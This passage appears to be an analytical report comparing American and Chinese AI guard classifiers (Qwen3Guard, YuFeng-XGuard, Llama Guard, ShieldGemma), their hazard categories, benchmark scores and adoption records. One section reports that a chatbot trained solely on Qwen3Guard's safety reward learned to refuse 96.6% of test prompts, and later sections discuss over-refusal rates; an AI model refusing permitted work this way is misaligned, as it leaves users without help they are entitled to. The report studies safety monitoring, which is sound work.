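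Stream checks a chatbot's reply as it is being written, because users usually see the reply before it is finished and a classifier that waits for the end may act too late. Gen could check the reply every few words, but it would have to reread everything from the start each time, while Stream reads each token once. Stream has two small classifiers attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. After every token of the reply, it gives a risk label and a category. To avoid false alarms, it flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

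Training Stream required labels for individual tokens, which people find hard to assign consistently. The team automated the task by cutting each harmful reply off after each token and having several models continue it. If Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for where the harm begins. A continuation can turn harmful even when the text before it is harmless, so a second model, Qwen3-235B, also had to classify the truncated reply itself as unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions and every token after it received the reply's label. Stream is slightly less accurate than Gen because it has to classify incomplete sentences.

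Zhao and colleagues say that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. About 27% of the training data is in Chinese, 22% in English and 10% in Korean, and the team used a translation model to produce examples in 15 other languages. Translated examples keep their original labels, so the training applies one policy across many languages. For most of the 119, the classifier has to rely on the existing language abilities of the underlying Qwen3 model. Zhao and colleagues also caution that its judgments may not reflect regional laws and social norms.

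Developers can also use a guard classifier to train another model. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot by rewarding it whenever Qwen3Guard rated its output safe. The chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. With its extended reasoning mode off, it refused 96.6% of a set of mostly harmful test prompts, up from 12.9% before the training. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and another guard classifier still rated 98.1% of the responses safe. A developer abroad who used Qwen3Guard this way would build its definition of harm into the chatbot, and an operator could not simply switch it off.

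### YuFeng-XGuard

Another Alibaba group, Alibaba-AAIG, built YuFeng-XGuard, which was published in January 2026. Like Qwen3Guard, it uses the Qwen3 architecture. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

The classifier's first token is either a code for a hazard category, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons, or "sec" for safe. The probability of that token is used as a confidence score, and the operator can set a different cut-off for each category. A children's education service might block sexual content at 0.3 and financial advice only at 0.9. The model can then write a short explanation if the operator wants one.

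Because the verdict comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still help a moderator decide an appeal, but the real cause of the verdict may be different. Lin and colleagues also tried asking for the explanation first, which made their standard model slightly less accurate. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, largely removed this disadvantage, but the team kept the verdict first because that order is faster.

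Operators can also change the larger version's policy at the time of use by adding a category or by widening or narrowing an existing one. One of the team's examples narrows "Medicine" to texts that encourage people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. Another narrows the terrorism category to texts that glorify the leaders of organisations that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognises as terrorist. Under that rule, the model passed a text that expressed sympathy for an armed group but praised no leader. An operator could substitute the US government's list and get different verdicts from the same model.

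To teach this skill, the team used another model to write new rules for existing examples, including rules that reversed the right answer. A harmless text might be paired with a rule that banned it. Like Meta's deletion of categories, this trains the model to recognize that the verdict depends on the rules as well as the text.

Large models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 labelled YuFeng-XGuard's 2.8 million basic training examples, and a more capable model checked the labels. Many of the texts came from public safety datasets that were already labelled. Some of these labels changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, under the YuFeng-XGuard team's standard. The team removed a portion of the conflicting examples, about 10% of the data.

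### The hazard categories side by side

YuFeng-XGuard's default list has 28 categories, twice as many as Llama Guard 4. Lin and colleagues took the list from S-Eval, a Chinese safety benchmark that several of them had helped write, because they preferred an established list to a new one. The table groups the categories of four classifiers by subject. It leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever categories the operator writes.

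| Subject | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, threats and weapons | Violent Crimes; Indiscriminate Weapons | Dangerous Content; Violence | Violent | Dangerous Weapons; Violent Terrorist Activities; Threats and Intimidation |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content; Sex Crimes | Sexually Explicit Information | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Pornographic Contraband |
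| Suicide and self-harm | Self-Harm | Dangerous Content | Suicide & Self-Harm | Physical Health; Mental Health |
| Hate, insults and harassment | Hate | Hate Speech; Harassment; Obscenity and Profanity | Unethical Acts | Abusive Curses; Cyberbullying |
| Theft, fraud, drugs and hacking | Non-Violent Crimes; Code Interpreter Abuse | – | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Property Infringement; Economic Crimes; Drug Crimes; Access Control; Malicious Code; Hacker Attack; Physical Security |
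| Personal data | Privacy | – | Personally Identifiable Information | Personal Privacy |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual Property | – | Copyright Violation | Commercial Secret |
| Defamation | Defamation | – | Unethical Acts | Defamation |
| Children | Child Exploitation | – | – | Minor Abuse and Exploitation; Corruption of Minors; Minor Delinquency |
| Professional advice | Specialized Advice | – | – | Finance; Medicine; Law |
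| Politics and public order | Elections | – | Politically Sensitive Topics | Social Disruption; Extremist Ideological Trends |
| General ethics | – | – | Unethical Acts | Social Ethics; Science Ethics |
| Attempts to override a chatbot's instructions | – | – | Jailbreak (prompts only) | – |

A dash means the list has no category for the subject, although a broader category may still cover some of the texts. For example, Qwen3Guard has no category for children, but sexual content involving a child would fall under its general sexual content category.

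All four lists cover violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or abuse, but their definitions differ. "Dangerous Content" in Google's ShieldGemma includes gaining access to firearms, while the closest item on the list for Meta's Llama Guard is producing unlicensed firearms. ShieldGemma could therefore classify a question about where to buy a hunting rifle legally as unsafe, while Llama Guard classifies it as safe. Qwen3Guard's sexual category covers any sexual references to individuals, while YuFeng-XGuard's concentrates on obscene and illegal material, so a mild love scene in a novel might fall under Qwen3Guard's category but not YuFeng-XGuard's.

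The lists differ most on politics. Llama Guard's "Elections" category covers factual errors about how elections work, such as when or where to vote. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category is much wider. Its definition covers falsehoods that someone deliberately invents or spreads about history, public figures or what a government has done, provided they are "demonstrably untrue" and could mislead the public or harm society.

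As written, this definition does not forbid criticizing a government or accurately describing a disputed event. However, the standard instruction for Gen includes only the category's name, so what the model flags depends on the examples that Qwen's models labelled. Those labels also determined which claims about history count as "demonstrably untrue".

YuFeng-XGuard has no category for political falsehoods. Its "Social Disruption" category includes incitement to illegal assemblies, and "Extremist Ideological Trends" includes ideologies that advocate the overthrow of established systems. How both categories apply depends on national law and politics. For example, a protest that is legal in London may be illegal in Beijing.

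### One medical question under two lists

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen a 70-year-old with kidney disease can safely take each day for a sore knee, and the chatbot recommends a dose.

Under Meta's "Specialized Advice" rule, AI models should not create content with specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A dose for a patient with kidney disease is specialised medical advice, so Llama Guard 4 should label a reply that gives one as unsafe, even if the dose is correct. There is also reason to flag the question, since the user is asking for such advice.

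The nearest category in Qwen3Guard's list is "Suicide & Self-Harm", which covers content that encourages or describes ways of hurting oneself. A user who asks for a safe dose is trying to avoid harm. None of the other categories fits either, so the label should be "safe" in both strict and loose mode.

Each classifier would be following its own rules, so neither verdict would be an error. If a laboratory used them to count harmful replies to 1,000 medical questions, it could get a high figure from Llama Guard and one near zero from Qwen3Guard. The gap would come from their rules, not from a difference in accuracy or between America and China. YuFeng-XGuard is from Alibaba, like Qwen3Guard, but its results would probably be closer to Llama Guard's because its "Medicine" category covers treatment plans from anyone without professional qualifications. ShieldGemma has no such category, so its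 results would probably be closer to Qwen3Guard's.

An operator could remove this disagreement by deleting "Specialized Advice" from the list Llama Guard receives. A false story that a government secretly cancelled flood relief would produce the opposite disagreement, because Qwen3Guard has a category for it, while Llama Guard's rules on defamation and elections cover only living people and voting.

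### Shared templates and separate definitions of harm

Chinese developers have adopted Meta's method. In both Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard, a language model receives a set of categories and a text, and begins its answer with a verdict. The Qwen team also reused Meta's wording. The developers did not need to adopt Meta's view of what is harmful, because the method works with any list of categories.

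A shared list of categories would help, but Inan and colleagues point out that two policies with identical categories can still differ on what counts as unsafe. Words such as "specialised", "obscene" and "extremist" need interpretation, and how a model applies them depends on its training. Meta's staff labelled the training examples for Llama Guard, and human raters labelled those for ShieldGemma. For the two Alibaba classifiers, mostly Chinese language models did the labelling. Policy-reading models reduce the problem because an operator can define these words, but no policy can cover every case.

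One of Meta's experiments suggests that examples help convey a definition of unsafe content more fully than category names and short descriptions do. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset labelled under OpenAI's policy and measured how well its scores separated harmful from harmless texts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.837 with Meta's own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding two to four examples for each category raised the score to 0.872. These differences are small and come from a single dataset, but they suggest that an American and a Chinese laboratory that wanted their classifiers to agree would gain more from exchanging labelled borderline cases than from adopting the same category names.

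## Experiments comparing American and Chinese guard classifiers

In most published comparisons, Chinese guard classifiers score higher than Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. However, Alibaba ran most of these comparisons, and each benchmark checks every classifier against one set of labels. A classifier can therefore lose points because of errors in interpreting a text or because its rules differ from those behind the labels.

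### How to read an F1 score

Suppose a tester gives a classifier 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and it flags 60 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 60/65, or 92%, because 60 of its 65 flags are right. Its recall is 60%, because it caught 60 of the 100 harmful prompts. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 120/165 ≈ 0.73

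Papers often multiply this by 100 and report 73.

A classifier that flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 40 of the harmless ones also scores 73 (160/220), but in a chatbot it would let through half as many harmful prompts and block eight times as many harmless ones.

The score also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. If the tester used 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 100, and the first classifier still flagged 5% of them, its score would fall from 73 to 57. A program that flagged everything would score 67 on the original 200 prompts, so a score in the sixties can be less impressive than it looks.

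### English and Chinese scores for the same model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Alibaba's classifier with seven others, most of them American. On seven sets of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 90.0, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 and the largest ShieldGemma averaged 70.0. On seven sets of English responses, the three averaged 83.9, 67.5 and 65.9 respectively.

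The figure of 90.0 overstates Qwen3Guard's performance, because the Qwen team counted whichever of the strict and loose modes scored higher on each benchmark. An operator can't choose that way without knowing the right answers. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a classifier that a mostly American team fine-tuned from an earlier Qwen model. On English responses, Qwen3Guard still leads in either mode, averaging 83.6 or 82.4, against 79.9 for the next-best classifier, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

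PolyGuard's developers also published a benchmark of the same name, which has about 29,000 texts in 17 languages, many of them translations. It is useful for comparing one model's English and Chinese scores, because the texts and labels correspond. If a classifier does worse in Chinese, the likely reason is that it reads Chinese less well or that the translation is poor, not that it follows different rules. Two Alibaba groups, the Qwen team and the developers of YuFeng-XGuard, ran the benchmark's responses through several classifiers:

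| Classifier | Qwen team, English | Qwen team, Chinese | *YuFeng-XGuard*, English | *YuFeng-XGuard*, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.8 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 54.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 51.3 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | – | – | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 78.4 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 78.9 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
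| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | – | – | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Llama Guard 4 scores 10 or 11 points lower in Chinese than in English, which is unsurprising because it does not support Chinese. It scores even lower in Arabic (46.8) and Japanese (49.6) in the Qwen team's test. But American origin is not a handicap in itself, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard loses only 1.1 points in Chinese, the same as YuFeng-XGuard and slightly less than Qwen3Guard.

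Llama Guard 4 is already 12 points behind Qwen3Guard in English, and language can't explain that gap. Meta's model may be worse at recognising harm, or the benchmark's labels may be closer to Alibaba's rules than to Meta's.

### What strict and loose mode do to the ranking

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", and its rank can change depending on whether these are counted as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *YuFeng-XGuard* reports average scores on prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic language. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scores 84.8 in strict mode, far ahead of Google's ShieldGemma at 54.0, but falls behind it in loose mode with 48.9. Llama Guard 4 scores 44.3.

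On the responses in RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard scores 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, while ShieldGemma scores 86.0. If Qwen3Guard's mode is fixed in advance, neither classifier wins on both prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard scores higher on prompts in strict mode and on responses in loose mode, and ShieldGemma scores higher in the other two cases.

American companies also disagree with each other about what counts as harmful. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from Aegis, an Nvidia dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Nvidia's labels are stricter, so a classifier that suits one dataset will flag too few or too many prompts by the other's standard.

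The Qwen team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version with only two labels, safe and unsafe. It scored 70.2 on OpenAI's prompts, while a three-label version scored 80.2 in loose mode. Much of that 10-point gain probably came from matching OpenAI's more permissive policy, since the three-label version scored only 67.9 in strict mode.

The team found these conflicts stronger for prompts than for responses. The team suggests that some dataset authors let borderline prompts pass because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others want to block them at the start.

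### Developers' choice of benchmarks

*YuFeng-XGuard* also reports the highest averages for its own models. Across ten sets of prompts, the larger version scored 82.8 and the smaller one 82.5. PolyGuard came next with 79.4, while Llama Guard 4 scored 68.1 and ShieldGemma 67.9.

YuFeng-XGuard's lead over PolyGuard comes from two of the ten benchmarks. One is S-Eval, which supplied YuFeng-XGuard's hazard categories and a large part of its training data, so the model should do well on it. The other measures over-refusal, the tendency to flag harmless prompts that look dangerous. On the other eight, PolyGuard averages 87.2 and YuFeng-XGuard 86.7.

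YuFeng-XGuard's over-refusal score of 41.9 may still be a real strength. Llama Guard 4 scored 34.0 on the same test, well ahead of Qwen3Guard, which scored 21.5 in loose mode and 10.0 in strict mode. A company that cares most about not annoying its users could reasonably prefer Meta's classifier to Qwen's.

When classifying responses, YuFeng-XGuard averages 85.7 across seven benchmarks, ahead of Qwen3Guard in either mode. That lead depends on one benchmark, S-Eval. Without it, Qwen3Guard in loose mode averages 85.9 and YuFeng-XGuard averages 84.9.

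The group behind YuFeng-XGuard published newer figures in November 2026, in *PGuard* (2026). PGuard is a small module attached to a chatbot, and it looks for signs of harm in the chatbot's internal activity as the text is processed. This avoids the expense of running a separate classifier. The comparison puts Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout:

| Classifier | Prompts, six benchmarks | Responses, eight benchmarks | Responses without S-Eval |
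|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 83.3 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 81.4 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 83.4 | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 82.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |
| PGuard, best version for responses | 83.6 | 86.0 | 85.7 |

These classifiers all score within three points of one another on prompts. On responses, WildGuard scores well below the best Alibaba models, but almost the whole gap comes from S-Eval, where WildGuard scores 42.9 and YuFeng-XGuard 91.0. WildGuard may be missing real harms that S-Eval includes and the other benchmarks don't. It may also be applying American researchers' rules to texts that Alibaba's researchers labelled under their own.

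*PGuard* includes Llama Guard 4 only in tests that combine images and text. In those tests, Llama Guard 4 averages 47.4 on prompts, while the best PGuard version averages 74.1. *PGuard* does not include ShieldGemma as a baseline. The November figures therefore don't show whether Meta's and Google's text classifiers have fallen further behind.

Both American and Chinese classifiers score poorly in these tests on biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. WildGuard scores 11.1, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8.5 and YuFeng-XGuard 21.0. Most of the questions are worded like ordinary science questions, which may be why the classifiers let them through.

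False alarms matter more in daily use than a benchmark with many harmful texts would suggest. *PGuard* also measures how often classifiers flag prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that the paper treats as harmless. Qwen3Guard-Gen flags 13.0% of them, YuFeng-XGuard 10.3% and WildGuard 5.5%. Some users do ask for harmful things, so some of these flags may be correct. But an operator who chose Qwen3Guard in strict mode for its benchmark scores could block about one prompt in eight.

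### Copied figures in OpenGuardrails

A comparison from outside Alibaba would be more convincing, and *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) appears at first to provide one. Its classifier comes from a company of the same name, and Li is at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Wang and Li say they followed the Qwen team's method to make the comparison fair.

However, their scores for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and the other non-Qwen classifiers are identical to those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, including all 42 in the table of English prompts. Separate runs of the same test seldom match so closely. For example, when the YuFeng-XGuard team tested Llama Guard 4 on ToxicChat, one of the same benchmarks, it got 42.6, while the Qwen team got 51.3.

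Wang and Li almost certainly copied scores from the Qwen team. Their table of Chinese prompts lists the same scores for XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests, as the Qwen team's table of Chinese responses. They seem to have put the column in the wrong table.

The two papers therefore contain only one measurement of the American classifiers, so their agreement is no evidence that the Qwen team's figures are right. Some of the copied rows are also wrong. For English prompts in RTP-LX, Wang and Li give the larger Qwen3Guard 91.6 in loose mode, but the Qwen team reported 74.8. A reader of the *OpenGuardrails* table would conclude that the choice of mode hardly matters.

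Comparing copied scores with a new one is also risky. On responses from SafeRLHF, a Chinese safety dataset, Wang and Li report 95.4 for their own classifier and copy scores of 42.5 to 70.5 for the others. But in the *YuFeng-XGuard* tests, Llama Guard 4 scores 87.4 on SafeRLHF instead of 42.5, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode scores 90.9 instead of 70.5. The teams probably used different selections of the data or different labels. If Wang and Li's selection was closer to the YuFeng-XGuard team's, most of their apparent lead on this dataset isn't real. Without SafeRLHF, their average lead over Qwen3Guard in strict mode on English responses falls from 8 points to about 2.

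*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two American universities and Fudan University in Shanghai, provides a better outside check. They ran existing classifiers on six multilingual benchmarks, two of which score prompts and responses separately, giving eight scores in total. The larger Qwen3Guard beat Llama Guard 4 on seven of the eight and averaged 69 against 55. Llama Guard 4 won only on prompts that mix several languages, by 63 to 56. Qwen3Guard's advantage over Llama Guard 4 in multilingual tests therefore also appears outside Alibaba's own testing, though these benchmarks have their own rules too.

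### Scoring one set of rules by another

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 200 prompts break both American and Chinese rules, 40 break only the Chinese rules, and 60 break neither. An American classifier flags 90 of the 100 prompts that break both sets of rules, and nothing else. Its F1 score against American labels is 180/190, or 95%. Against Chinese labels, the same outputs score 180/230, or 78%, which is 17 points lower because the 40 prompts that break only the Chinese rules now count as misses.

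BabelSafe is a large-scale case of this problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, covering 13 language settings. The Chinese sources yielded 157 rules and the Korean source yielded 20. The English rules come from a NIST framework and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some rules concern the duties of AI developers, such as labelling AI-generated content or keeping a human in charge, and Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard have no categories for most of these duties.

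The benchmark has prompts at increasing levels of difficulty. Seed prompts break a rule fairly openly or come close to it without doing so. Refined prompts hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language, and their harmless counterparts mention forbidden things for a legitimate purpose. The responses are deliberately close to the boundary. The F1 scores, multiplied by 100, are:

| Classifier | Seed prompts | Refined prompts | Responses |
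|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 48 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 45 | 27 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 61 | 8 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), given the rule | 85 | 84 | 61 |
| BabelGuard (7B), given the rule | 97 | 90 | 66 |

Qwen3Guard does better than Llama Guard 4 on seed prompts but worse on refined ones, where it catches only 4% of the violations and Llama Guard 4 catches 16%. Both miss nearly all violations in responses. The small Llama Guard 3 has a higher F1 score than either on refined prompts and responses, but only because it flags so many texts. It flags about 45% of both harmful and harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

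Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard, the team's own classifier, received the rule that each text might break. The others used their built-in rules, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they could recognise a violation if they were given the rule.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tested more directly how much lacking a rule can lower a guard's score. They left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's first stage of training, then tested it on texts about those rules, with and without supplying the rule. Supplying the rule raised its score from 72 to 83 on seed prompts, from 69 to 82 on refined prompts and from 42 to 59 on responses. The model and the texts were the same in both cases, so the missing rule accounts for these differences of 11 to 17 points.

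The remaining errors are harder to interpret because some labels are open to dispute. Five language models labelled the texts, and the team kept only the texts on which at least four agreed. When people judged a sample, their individual answers matched the labels 88.1% of the time for seed prompts but only 72.6% for responses.

The S-Eval results in *YuFeng-XGuard* support the same conclusion as BabelGuard's. On S-Eval responses, Llama Guard 4 scored 43.2 and Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 78.5. The American gpt-oss-safeguard, which had received the YuFeng-XGuard team's labelling standards, scored 86.9. An American model with the relevant Chinese rules thus did better than a Chinese model that followed slightly different ones. The comparison isn't clean, because gpt-oss-safeguard is also larger and reasons before it answers.

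### Politically sensitive prompts

The widest gaps between American and Chinese classifiers are on political content. The Qwen team built an in-house Chinese dataset called PolST, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses on politically sensitive topics. The team labelled 862 of the prompts and half of the responses as harmful.

| Classifier | PolST prompts | PolST responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 18.9 | 22.9 |
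| ShieldGemma (27B) | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 72.3 | 85.3 |

If Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms, its score of 18.9 would mean that it caught about 90 of the 862 harmful prompts. Meta may have intended this, since its rules have no general category for political falsehoods. An American developer could read this result as evidence that Llama Guard does not censor politics.

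Qwen3Guard's own scores should also be interpreted with caution. More than 60% of the prompts are harmful by the Qwen team's labels, so a program that flagged every prompt would score 75.8, more than Qwen3Guard does in loose mode. Qwen3Guard's score drops 16 points from strict to loose mode, which suggests that it classifies many of these prompts as controversial rather than unsafe.

Qwen3Guard in strict mode leads Llama Guard 4 by 37 points across the Qwen team's three sets of Chinese prompts, but by 21 points when PolST is excluded. Anyone choosing a classifier for Chinese users outside mainland China has good reason to use the smaller figure. The larger one also depends on the Qwen team's judgment of which political statements are harmful, because PolST is in-house.

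### Separating skill from policy

F1 scores don't show how often two classifiers give the same verdict. Llama Guard 4 flags 30% of BabelSafe's harmful seed prompts, and Qwen3Guard flags 44%. They agree on 86% of the prompts if Qwen3Guard flags everything that Llama Guard 4 does, but on only 26% if they flag entirely different prompts. The published figures fit both cases. To find the true rate, a tester has to compare the two verdicts on each prompt, which doesn't require labels or a decision about whose rules are right.

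*YuFeng-XGuard* tested Alibaba's model of the same name and the American model gpt-oss-safeguard on the same new rules, which is part of what a fair test of skill would need. On rules for an online shop, YuFeng-XGuard scored 91 and gpt-oss-safeguard 77. Nearly all of the flags from both models were right, but YuFeng-XGuard caught 84% of the violations and gpt-oss-safeguard 64%. On rules that widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard scored 75 and gpt-oss-safeguard 67, and about half of gpt-oss-safeguard's flags were wrong. However, Alibaba wrote both tests and had trained YuFeng-XGuard on rule changes of this kind.

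A more neutral experiment could work as follows:

1. American and Chinese researchers jointly collect texts in English and Chinese, and human translators produce each text in the other language.
2. People from both countries label every text twice, once under a written American set of rules and once under a written Chinese set.
3. The researchers run each classifier with its default rules, then with the American rules and then with the Chinese rules. They first adjust the cut-offs on separate texts, so that all the classifiers raise false alarms equally often.
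4. They publish every verdict, so that others can calculate both accuracy and agreement.

Accuracy on texts that get the same label under both sets of rules would measure skill, because a mistake on them is wrong under either policy. The texts with different labels would show which policy a classifier follows by default. If Llama Guard missed political falsehoods under its own rules but caught them when given the Chinese rules, the difference would be due to policy. If it still missed them, it might lack the skill to recognise them, or it might be unable to depart from the rules it learned in training. Testers could distinguish these two explanations by giving it unfamiliar rules on a neutral subject, such as which goods a shop may sell. If it applied those rules well but still failed to apply the political ones, training probably fixed its policy.

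## Records of who uses the tools

Alibaba's researchers ran Llama Guard and ShieldGemma to compare them with their own classifiers, so their papers document Chinese use of American tools. This is research use, and a laboratory can test a classifier once without putting it in a product. Companies that build the tools into products and governments that use them in official tests leave other records, such as public statements, code contributions, software integrations and download counts.

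Users' own statements are the most informative records, because users can explain how they use a tool. Download counts are much harder to interpret. Someone who runs a downloaded tool on a private network may leave no trace, so records can confirm that an institution uses a tool but can rarely show that it doesn't.

### Institutions that name Inspect

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, retired its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to the AI Security Institute's June 2026 announcement of its Engineering Playbook. Apollo said it would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features, and singled out the secure sandboxes for agents and the tools for studying a model's internal workings. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an American nonprofit that tests leading models, called Inspect central to its evaluations.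 It has built an open-source cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to the framework.

AISI chose these examples to promote its software and had little reason to quote anyone who tried Inspect and gave it up. The examples are still good evidence, because replacing a working framework with Inspect or building a platform on it takes far more effort than praising it.

The same announcement says that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit, but does not name them. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute had already said that other countries' AI safety institutes were among the contributors to the code. Two state-backed institutions, CAISI in the United States and Shanghai AI Laboratory in China, confirm in their own reports that they have used Inspect.

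xAI ran its hacking tests for Grok 4 in Inspect, according to a 2025 table compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table covers tests reported by eight developers and cites xAI's own model card for this entry. One of xAI's tests was Cybench, which is also part of Inspect Evals. Anthropic reported Cybench results too, but the table lists a different setup for its hacking tests, a sandbox based on a version of Linux for security testers. The two companies' scores may therefore differ because of the setup as well as the models.

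The table also lists no safety classification for xAI's hacking tests. xAI adopted the British government's software without setting a threshold for the results, whereas Google compared its results with warning levels it had set in advance.

The table has "Not Mentioned" under hacking tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. This is weak evidence that the three companies don't use Inspect, because they had reported no such tests with any software and could be using Inspect without reporting it. Their safety reporting is sparse in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives all three an F for risk assessment. None had published a safety framework, and only Z.ai had answered the institute's survey.

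Outside evaluators can also use Inspect to test a model whose developer does not use it. According to the 2025 table, AISI and Apollo Research helped replicate Anthropic's tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both organisations rely on Inspect, so they probably used it for at least some of that work.

### Contributors, stars and forks

The number of contributors to Inspect's code grew from just over 50 in late 2024 to more than 240 by June 2026. Interest on GitHub, which hosts the code, also grew between late August 2025 and June 2026. Stars rose about 69%, from 1,281 to 2,170, and forks rose about 92%, from 286 to 550. The earlier figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, an entry in an index of open-source software, and the later ones from Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*.

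A GitHub star is a bookmark that a person can add without installing anything. A fork is a copy of the code in a user's own GitHub account. Some people fork a project to adapt it for their institution, and others only to propose a small correction to the original. Most ordinary users need neither, since they can install Inspect with a single command.

Contributing code is better evidence of use, because contributors usually have to run the software to check their changes. But the total number of contributors includes both people who corrected a spelling mistake and people who wrote the connection to a new model provider. Their nationality is also hard to determine, since GitHub does not require users to state their country or employer. Names are unreliable evidence, because a Chinese engineer could be among the 240 under a pseudonym and an engineer with a Chinese name may work in California.

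Benchmarks are a little easier to trace to a country. Inspect's list includes Tencent's AutoCodeBench, but anyone can adapt a public benchmark for the framework, so the listing does not show that Tencent uses Inspect.

Contributor numbers will probably become less useful for tracking use of Inspect Evals across borders, now that Generality Labs restricts who may add code. A foreign laboratory that lists its benchmark in the register instead may never appear among the contributors, so the register could become the better record.

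### What a million downloads can mean

On 11 June 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Gen showed 1,334,225 downloads in the previous month. The number of users was almost certainly far smaller. Many companies test their software automatically on temporary cloud machines, and each new machine may download the model again. A system that downloaded it every ten minutes would do so 4,320 times in 30 days, so about 310 such systems could account for the whole figure.

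PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, a software vendor's page from the same month, lists 3.1 million downloads of the model since its release in September 2025. If both figures are right, 43% of all downloads came in a single month. A few large automated systems or a wave of new users could cause such a jump. PromptLayer may also have mistaken a monthly count for a total.

Hugging Face's count leaves out downloads from other sites. Qwen also released the classifier on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, where many Chinese developers are likely to get it. The Hugging Face count therefore probably understates use in China more than use elsewhere.

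American classifiers have large counts too. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a small model that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot, had 4,494,080 downloads on Hugging Face on 9 September 2026, probably also for one month. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, showed 864.4K beside ShieldGemma in May 2026, presumably its number of downloads. These counts don't show which classifier is most popular, since they come from different sites and dates and may cover different periods. Prompt Guard also does a different job from Llama Guard.

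Meta probably knows more than the public about where its users are. Before granting access to Prompt Guard or Llama Guard 3 on Hugging Face, it asks for a name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and the form also records a location based on the person's IP address. The public counter shows only a total. Meta's records would still miss people who get a model from someone else's copy.

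Compressed copies of guard models are common, because developers compress models to run on cheaper hardware. By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 15 compressed versions of the larger Llama Guard 3. One of them, tensorblock's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-GGUF*, had 38 downloads in a month. Hayanie's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*, a compressed Qwen3Guard, had six monthly downloads in September 2026. Counting derivative models would therefore exaggerate how widely people use them.

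People who use copies may also be running a slightly different tool. Ollama's copy of the smallest ShieldGemma stores most of its parameters in about 4 bits each, and normally gives the user only "Yes" or "No", without the score. For a user who sees only the more probable word, the cut-off is in effect fixed at 0.5. Mild compression may do little harm. When Meta stored Llama Guard 3's parameters in 8 bits, the model's F1 score on English responses fell only from 0.939 to 0.936, though 4-bit storage compresses the model further.

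### Qwen3Guard in Western software

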